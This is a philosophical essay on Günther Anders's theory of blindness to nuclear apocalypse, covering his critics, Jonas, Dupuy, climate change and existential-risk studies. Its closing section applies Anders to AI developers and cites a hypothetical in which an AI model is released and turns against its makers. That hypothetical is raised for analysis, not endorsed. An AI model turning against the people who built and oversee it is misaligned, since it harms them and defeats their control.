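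Anders half suspected that people refuse to see the danger rather than being unable to. In the 1956 essay he wonders whether people call out "I know, I know!" so that they will not have to know any more. He also admits that he does not know whether feeling can expand, and suggests that the belief that it can't may come from laziness. His examples fit either a refusal or a limit on feeling, but the difference matters because people can overcome a refusal more easily.

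The history of nuclear fear also counts against the idea of a fixed limit. Paul Boyer shows in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) that Americans feared the bomb intensely in the first years after Hiroshima, but that this fear had faded by about 1950. It returned with later crises, and in 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war. A permanent feature of human nature cannot by itself explain why fear rises and falls. Anders could answer that even at its height the fear was too small for the danger, but he never says how much fear would be enough.

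### The belief in progress

In section 14 of the 1956 essay, Anders blames the belief in progress as well as human nature. People who believed that history automatically gets better could not imagine a bad end, because they thought that history had no end and that whatever looked bad had simply not improved yet. He thinks this attitude outlasted the belief, so even people who no longer believed in progress still expected a future. The threat of hell had at least taught earlier Christians what it was to fear something beyond all measure.

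Anders connects this with people's short view of time. He says that a person in 1956 could think of 1967 as the future, but could not clearly picture the year 2500 or see the people living then as anyone's descendants. In *Die atomare Drohung* he adds that consumers get what they want so quickly that they forget the future is uncertain. He offers no evidence for this claim, and it would hardly explain blindness to the danger in poor countries.

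The argument about progress is easier to check. If it were the whole explanation, people who still expect the end of the world should be especially alert to the bomb. Millions of American evangelicals have expected it, and Boyer describes in *When Time Shall Be No More* (1992) how many popular preachers found nuclear war foretold in the Bible. But they often concluded that the war was unavoidable and believed that God would rescue the faithful, so they could picture the end without much wish to prevent it. This supports Anders's distinction between the old apocalypse and the naked one, but it also means that losing the belief in progress would not by itself cure apocalypse-blindness.

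### Work that hides its results

Anders finds the next cause in how people work. According to the eighteenth thesis, the staff of Hitler's extermination camps thought they had done nothing because they had "only worked". Anders thinks modern work in general hides the finished product from the worker and lets nobody feel answerable for it. A worker can therefore do the job conscientiously without needing a conscience. In the 1956 essay he calls this way of acting "medial", meaning that a person joins in without being fully active or fully passive.

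Pressing a button takes none of the effort that reminds workers they are doing something. It also separates the place of the act from the place of the suffering, a separation Anders coined the word "schizotopia" to describe. He expected a nuclear war to involve less hatred than any earlier war, because attackers and victims would never see each other.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, collected in *Obedience to Authority* (1974), support this part of the argument better than the donation studies do. Milgram ordered participants to give a man what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. With the man in another room, 65% went up to the highest level. When they had to press his hand onto a metal plate, 30% did. When someone else operated the switch and the participant only helped with another part of the procedure, 37 out of 40 stayed to the end. Distance and the division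 of labour made a large difference, as Anders would have predicted, though some participants may have guessed that the shocks were fake.

### Experts and harmless names

People also leave the bomb to those they consider competent. In the Commandments, Anders argues that the division of labour teaches people that every problem belongs to a department, and that they may not interfere in someone else's. Soon they feel that they need not interfere, which also spares them the fear. In the 1956 essay he sums up this attitude as "what I cannot do does not concern me", and applies it to Germans who knew about the death camps but went on living as if they did not.

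The seventeenth thesis gives a West German example. In April 1957, 18 leading physicists publicly opposed nuclear weapons for the Bundeswehr. By Anders's account, Adenauer told them that they were not competent in such matters and should not meddle. Anders replied that in a democracy everyone has to meddle in the question of survival, and that claiming a monopoly on it proves moral incompetence. He later dedicated *Die atomare Drohung* to one of the 18, Max Born.

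This explanation does not fit easily with *Escaping Affect*. Anders says that people stop seeing a danger when they can do nothing about it, whereas Cameron and Payne's participants felt less when they expected to be asked to do something. Both could be true in different situations, and some people may use powerlessness as an excuse because they fear what they would otherwise have to do.

Language helps to make the danger seem small, which is the subject of chapter VIII. In the Commandments, Anders complains about a hydrogen bomb test that its organisers called "Operation Grandpa", and about the phrase "clean bombs". Adenauer had described tactical nuclear weapons as little more than a development of artillery. In the nineteenth thesis, Anders calls even the word "weapon" a lie, because it puts the bomb in the same class as a pistol. He thought such words were more effective than false statements,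 since nobody thinks to contradict a single word.

In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987), the American scholar Carol Cohn describes this effect in herself. She spent time among specialists in nuclear strategy, who spoke of "clean bombs" and "surgically clean strikes". As she learned their vocabulary, she became less afraid of nuclear war and found it harder to speak about the victims. Hers is one person's account, but she observed the change directly, which Anders did not.

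### Claude Eatherly

For Anders, Major Claude Eatherly embodied the whole problem. Eatherly flew a weather plane, the *Straight Flush*, over Hiroshima about an hour before the bombing and reported that the sky was clear enough. Many accounts wrongly say that he dropped the bomb, which was carried by the *Enola Gay*, flown by Paul Tibbets. After the war Eatherly committed forgeries and burglaries and spent long periods in a veterans' hospital in Texas. Anders read about him and wrote to him there in June 1959, and they corresponded until July 1961.

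Anders thought Eatherly had become guilty without being at fault. Eatherly had sent a weather report, one small step in a process whose result he could neither see nor take in. His doctors treated his guilt as an illness, but Anders thought it was the healthy reaction of a man who refused to say he had only done his job. In the eighteenth thesis, Anders counts him among the victims of the bombing.

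In *The Hiroshima Pilot* (1964), the journalist William Bradford Huie disputed this portrait. He argued that Eatherly had shown little remorse before reporters took an interest in him, that his crimes had more ordinary motives, and that he resented missing the fame of the *Enola Gay*'s crew. Ronnie Dugger's *Dark Star* (1967) is more sympathetic and takes his guilt seriously. Eatherly was ill and eager to please, so his letters to Anders, who admired him, cannot settle which account is right.

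Even if Anders was right about Eatherly, the case does not show that distance prevents remorse. Eatherly was further from the killing than Tibbets, who said all his life that he had no regrets. They took part in the same operation, so the nature of their work cannot fully explain why their consciences differed so much. Eatherly can illustrate what Anders wanted people to feel, but his case is poor evidence for why most people do not feel it.

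### Murder, not suicide

Dawsey objects on political grounds that if the gap is a failure of comprehension common to everyone, it leaves out the conflict between workers and owners. Anders invites this criticism by presenting Marx's theory that ideas lag behind the economy as just one example of a wider set of gaps, and by saying it would be absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. He is right that a bomb kills both classes, but they do not profit equally from making it.

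Yet Anders saw the danger of blaming everyone. His reasons for rejecting the phrase "suicide of humanity" already appear in the 1956 essay. He argues that most people never wanted, planned or built the bomb, and that talk of suicide gives those who do control it an alibi, because it makes everybody a potential accomplice and nobody actually guilty. For the same reason, he withdraws the "we" in his own sentences about the apocalypse we have made.

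In *Die atomare Drohung*, Anders also argues that the arms industry does not merely respond to political tension but needs it and therefore produces it. He claims that 18 million Americans, not counting their families, made their living from the defence industry in 1963. This figure is surely far too high, since it would have been more than a quarter of all employed Americans. He did not overlook economic interests, but he does not explain how they work, including which firms and officials pressed for which weapons and who could have stopped them.

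Anders also breaks his own rule. In the seventeenth thesis he warns that people who fail to interfere risk "collective suicide", though he puts the phrase in quotation marks. In the 1956 essay, a few lines after rejecting the alibi, he says the possible victims are guilty too if they do not warn others. He can defend this by separating guilt for building the bomb from guilt for keeping silent about it. But guilt for silence cannot be equal either, because a newspaper editor or a member of parliament can do more than a miner. Anders may be right that they are all equally unable to imagine a nuclear war, but that would not make them equally responsible for preventing one.

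## What did Anders ask people to do, and what did later thinkers on risk take from him?

### Learning to fear

Anders asked people first to change themselves and then to change policy. One chapter of his 1956 essay is about training the "moral imagination". Since people cannot unlearn how to make the bomb, he thought they could close the Promethean gap only by stretching their imagination and feeling. He believed that feelings can stretch, and pointed to great music, which can move listeners on a scale they never reach in ordinary life. But he admitted that he could give no instructions, and that each person has to try without knowing whether the attempt will succeed.

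Anders also noticed that his exercises resemble the "human engineering" he attacks in the same book, which trains people's bodies to meet the demands of machines. Both ask people to alter themselves because technology has outgrown them. He replies that human engineering fits people to machines so that they can serve them better, whereas his exercises have the opposite purpose and are meant to help people take in what the machines do and answer for it. This reply defends the aim of the exercises but leaves their method as vague as before.

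Anders makes the demand more concrete in the thirteenth of his Theses, where he says that to imagine nothingness is to fear it, so people who want to expand their imagination must increase their capacity for fear. He rejects the cliché that everyone already lives in an "age of anxiety" and thinks his contemporaries are unable to be afraid. President Roosevelt had promised "freedom from fear", but Anders wants the freedom to fear. He rewrites the biblical commandment as "Frighten your neighbour as yourself". He wants people to fear for everyone, including later generations, and to ignore anyone who calls this cowardice. Their fear should also drive them into the streets rather than under the bed.

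Fear may also do the reverse. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 articles, with more than 27,000 participants. They found that frightening messages on average changed people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and changed them more when the message also told people what they could do about the danger. This gives Anders some support, but many of the studies were about health, and one person can do much less about a nuclear war than about a health risk they can reduce by stopping smoking or getting vaccinated.

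Anders expected most attempts to fail. In the fourteenth thesis he calls even failure healthy, because people who notice that they cannot fear enough will be warier of starting something else whose effects exceed their fear. At the end of the Theses he gives those who have lost hope a maxim he calls cynical: if we are desperate, what of it, let us carry on as though we were not. This may keep a convinced activist going, but it gives a frightened neighbour little idea of what to do.

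### Jonas and the worse forecast

The philosopher Hans Jonas made a similar demand twenty years later. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argues that people have a duty to picture the distant effects of their technology and then to call up a feeling that matches the picture. When forecasts disagree, people should give more weight to the worse one. Jonas's main reason is that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity to improve a life that is already bearable.

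Jonas and Anders became friends as students in the early 1920s, when Jonas greatly admired Anders. They fell out for a time, and in 1974 Anders wrote that he was delighted to have resumed the friendship after almost half a century. In 1978 Jonas told him that "yours is the terrible voice of the present". Dries (2012) writes in *Die Welt als Vernichtungslager* that Jonas's late work draws on the idea of the Promethean gap, mostly without saying so, and that the two men discussed technology in their letters. There is good evidence that Anders influenced Jonas, but not that Jonas took his rule about forecasts from him.

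Anders and Jonas also both extended responsibility to people who do not exist yet. In the seventh thesis, Anders calls our grandchildren "neighbours in time". Fallout from a bomb test harms them as well as us, and if we set fire to our house, the flames will leap to cities not yet built. Dries and Walker describe Jonas as developing this thought in parallel, which is a more cautious claim than saying he borrowed it from Anders. Jonas also tried to prove that humanity ought to exist, but Anders offers no such proof.

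The rule about forecasts works best when only one side predicts a catastrophe. In the dispute over deterrence, both sides could predict one, because a defender of the bomb could say that giving it up would make nuclear war more likely. Anyone choosing between them must then ask which predicted catastrophe is more probable, a question the rule was supposed to make less important.

### Mourning in advance

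*Die atomare Drohung* opens with a fable in which Noah frightens his neighbours. He has planned a fleet of a hundred arks, but he tears up the plans because nobody believes the flood is coming. He then puts on sackcloth and covers his head with ashes, which only a man who has lost a child or his wife may do, and walks into the city. A curious crowd asks him who has died. He answers that many people have, and that they themselves are the dead. When they ask when this happened, he says, "Tomorrow."

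Noah explains that after the flood nobody will be left to mourn, so he has come to mourn tomorrow's dead today. He goes home, washes off the ashes and enters his workshop. That evening a carpenter knocks and offers to help him build an ark, "so that it may become false". A roofer joins them because it is already raining over the mountains.

The date of the fable has caused some confusion because Anders almost certainly used its title, "Die beweinte Zukunft", twice. Heiser (2023), in *The Noah Complex*, dates the fable to 1961, the year before the Cuban missile crisis. Mosshammer (2012), in *Der Begriff der Geschichte bei Günther Anders*, places a text with the same title in New York in 1946. Finci-Pocrnja (2015), in *Der Schriftsteller-Philosoph im Exil*, analyses a parable of about forty pages from Anders's published diaries that also has this title but is set in a hospital. It too warns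 that the bomb could destroy the world. If Anders really wrote it in 1946, he had found something to say about the bomb several years earlier than he later remembered, though he may have revised the diary before publishing it.

Anders also mourned in advance outside fiction. In a 1964 speech, he commemorated the dead of three world wars, including the one that had not happened. According to Mosshammer, he gave the same reason as Noah.

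Anders's fable of Noah has a flaw as a story about preventing nuclear war, because an ark does not stop a flood. It can only save some people from drowning, which makes it closer to a fallout shelter than to disarmament. Heiser compares Noah with the rich investors who asked the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff where to build their bunkers. They see the apocalypse coming but would rather escape it than prevent it. Anders's Noah at least wanted a hundred arks, but the comparison shows that fear alone does not make people care about anyone else's survival.

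### Dupuy and the warning that refutes itself

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy has used this fable more than anyone else. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he quotes it at length and calls Anders the most profound and daring of the thinkers who reflected on the catastrophes of the twentieth century. Dupuy's "enlightened doomsaying" means treating a future catastrophe as real so that people will act to avoid it. Anders was only one of its sources. Dupuy had already presented the idea in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), which relies heavily on Jonas, two years before the publication of the French study of Anders from which he quotes the fable. Ware (2022), in *Beginning Again at the End*, credits enlightened doomsaying to both Anders and Dupuy, but the theory is Dupuy's.

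Like Anders, Dupuy thinks that people can know about a danger without believing in it. The precautionary principle is the policy of guarding against serious harm before science is certain. Dupuy objects to it because it treats a lack of knowledge as the obstacle to action. He says scientists had warned about global warming for more than a quarter of a century and hardly anyone acted.

He argues that people will believe in a catastrophe only if they see it as part of the actual future. But if they believe in it and prevent it, it was never part of the future and the warning was false. If the disaster comes, people give the prophet no thanks and may even blame him for it, and if it does not, they laugh at him. Dupuy quotes Jonas's defence of such alarmists: "To have been wrong may have been their merit."

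One ordinary way to resolve the paradox is to read a warning as a prediction of what will happen unless people act, so that acting does not refute it. When a traffic report warns of congestion and the road stays clear because drivers avoid it, nobody accuses the radio station of lying. Dupuy accepts this as a description of prevention, but he worries that it turns the catastrophe into one possibility among many, which is too unreal to move anyone to act.

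He proposes instead that people think of time as a loop. They should imagine themselves after the catastrophe, look back on it as fixed, and let that view guide what they do now. This seems to rule out preventing the catastrophe, but Dupuy replies that a disaster becomes necessary only by happening. Until then it need not occur, and afterwards it looks as if it had always been inevitable. He finds the same double view in Greek tragedy, where Oedipus kills his father at a crossroads both by accident and by fate.

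A small calculation shows the limits of the paradox. Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 20% if nobody worries about it, and that a public forecast of *x* lowers it to 20% × (1 − *x*), because a more alarming forecast leads to more precautions. A forecast of 100% brings the risk down to zero, and a forecast of zero leaves it at 20%, so both are wrong. But a forecast of one in six, or about 17%, produces a risk of exactly one in six. Forecasters can therefore allow for the effect of their own warning and still be right, as long as they do not claim certainty.

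Dupuy could answer, perhaps rightly, that a figure of 17% frightens nobody. But that is a psychological problem, and he offers no evidence that imagining time as a loop makes people more active. It might equally make them give up. The carpenter in the fable does not need the theory either. He offers to help because he thinks something can still change.

Evidence can also support successful warnings. After governments restricted ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, scientists measured the chemicals' decline and calculated what would have happened without the treaty. Anders's warnings lack this kind of support because nobody can rerun the Cold War without the peace movement.

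Dupuy departs from both Anders and Jonas on future generations. He argues that they are anonymous, potential people in whom nobody can take a personal interest, and that they can give us nothing in return. He therefore bases our duty on the fate of humanity, and so on ourselves, because a closed future would destroy the meaning of everything people have done so far. This is close to Anders's idea of the second death of the past. But it makes the duty depend on what the future does for us, which is an odd reason to spare a child born in 2100 from radiation sickness because it leaves out the child's own suffering.

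### Refusing the work

In chapter IX Anders proposes an oath for everyone who works, modelled on the Hippocratic oath. According to Dries and Walker, people promise to check whether a job serves mass destruction, directly or indirectly, before taking it, to give up any job that does, and to tell others what such work is for. They keep the promise through a product strike. Ordinary strikers want better pay or conditions, but Anders says in his 1964 speech that product strikers should refuse the work however well it pays. Mosshammer explains that Anders saw this as a gain in freedom, because people are free only if they have a say in what they make.

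The demand fits Anders's diagnosis that the division of labour hides the results of work, but this also makes the demand hard to carry out. A worker who makes valves may not know whether they will end up in a missile or a milking machine. Employers can also replace one person who refuses. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American bomb project in 1944, when he learned that Germany was no longer building a bomb, and the project went on without him. Anders considered individual strikes pointless and hoped for a "hydra of good will", many separate initiatives that resist wherever they can.

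The 18 physicists who opposed nuclear weapons for the Bundeswehr came closer to what he wanted. They jointly declared that none of them would help to make, test or use atomic weapons. West Germany never built a bomb, although its treaties and its dependence on the United States probably mattered more than the physicists' refusal.

In the twenty-first thesis, Anders gives a test for products as well as for jobs. He argues that devices have effects merely by existing, so a bomb that nobody drops still blackmails everyone within reach. People should therefore ask a device, as if it could speak, what principle is built into it, and should own and use only things whose principles they could adopt as their own. He says the principle of nuclear weapons is that it makes no difference what they destroy. The test adapts Kant's rule that people should act only on maxims they could want everyone to follow.

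It gives a clear answer about the hydrogen bomb, which has hardly any other use. It is much less help with the industrial production of ammonia, which supplies both fertiliser for much of the world's food and raw material for explosives. Anders recognised this difficulty for science in chapter IX, where he says that basic research is by its nature "condemned to ambiguity", because nobody can know in advance whether others will use it well or badly. Stopping all research on suspicion might mean losing the good along with the bad.

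The same 18 physicists illustrate the problem, because they also wanted the peaceful use of atomic energy promoted by every possible means. Anders later refused to distinguish between peaceful and military use. In ten theses on the 1986 Chernobyl accident, he classed both power stations and bombs as "nuclear terrorism".

In December of that year he went further in the magazine *natur*, defending violence against the nuclear lobby as self-defence in an emergency. Even close allies refused to support this position, and a book of responses came out in 1987.

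### Climate change

Dries and Walker list several thinkers who have drawn on Anders in writing about environmental disaster, including Dupuy and the French philosophers Jean-Luc Nancy and Bruno Latour. Anders says in chapter XI that we let our crimes take the form of natural catastrophes, behind which the people responsible disappear, a remark that seems especially relevant to environmental disaster.

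Anders's advice is harder to apply to climate change. He wanted to prolong the reprieve, and each year without a nuclear war is a success. Paoli argues in *Geist und Müll* (2023) that gaining time is not enough for the climate. The physics supports this. Global temperature rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, by about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. They now emit around 40 billion tonnes a year, which adds nearly 0.02°C. Another year of emissions at this rate therefore makes the climate worse, whereas a year without nuclear war leaves the world about as safe as before.

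A product strike would therefore be only part of the remedy. People can refuse to drill for oil, but they also have to build power lines, heat pumps and new steelworks, and decide who pays for them. Anders has much to say about what people should refuse to make, but he gives very little guidance on what to build instead.

### Existential-risk studies

The academic study of existential risk seems to have taken little from Anders. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), one of its founding papers, does not cite him. Like Anders, though, Bostrom separates the end of humanity from every lesser disaster and thinks people are badly prepared for a danger they cannot learn about by trial and error. He recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. This resembles Anders's product strike, but Bostrom has much more faith that technology can protect people from technology.

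Bostrom and Anders disagree about why extinction would be so bad. For Bostrom, the main loss is the enormous number of people who could have lived and everything they could have achieved. Anders thinks more about the dead, whom nobody would remember.

Among historians of the field, Émile Torres, a prominent critic of Bostrom, discusses Anders in *Human Extinction* (2023) as one of the philosophers who took human extinction seriously after Hiroshima. Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020) traces the idea of human extinction back to the Enlightenment, which counts against Anders's belief that hardly anyone before 1945 had conceived of a naked apocalypse. But he was right that people had never before had the means to cause one.

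### AI developers who admit their fear

Robert Bellafiore of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, applied Anders to AI in the magazine Compact in September 2026. He starts from the strange fact that people at the leading AI companies warn that their own products could destroy humanity. He thinks this would not have surprised Anders, who described how people can do monstrous things as part of an ordinary job. On this view, an engineer could release an AI model that turns against its makers with as little thought as a pilot gives to a routine flight.

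Bellafiore also uses Anders's idea of "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel at having been born rather than designed, as their machines were. He thinks some futurists want to merge with AI because they hope to escape this shame by becoming products themselves. The reading is ingenious, but he gives no evidence of what these futurists feel.

The comparison with the pilot has a weakness. Anders's typical worker does not think about the result of the work, but in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that AI posed a risk of extinction. Anders could answer that he never claimed everyone was calm, as his defence of the 18 physicists shows. He could add that he distinguished knowing from grasping, so the signatures are little evidence of what the signatories can imagine.

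The physicists, though, promised to do no weapons work, while the AI companies went on building. Anders would probably say that the fear he asked for would have changed what the companies did. But some developers say they continue because less careful rivals would otherwise build the technology first. They may be mistaken or self-serving, but a person could fully grasp the danger and still accept this argument, just as a person could fear nuclear war and support deterrence. If Anders treats people who stay silent as blind and people who raise the alarm as merely knowing about the danger, then only refusing to do the work could show that someone had understood it.

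Bellafiore sees little chance of restraining technology and concludes that people can only enlarge their moral imagination. That conclusion leaves out the other half of what Anders asked for, a product strike meant to restrain what people make. The strike may suit AI better than it suited the bomb, because thousands of nuclear weapons already existed when Anders proposed it, while nobody has yet built the AI systems that worry developers most.
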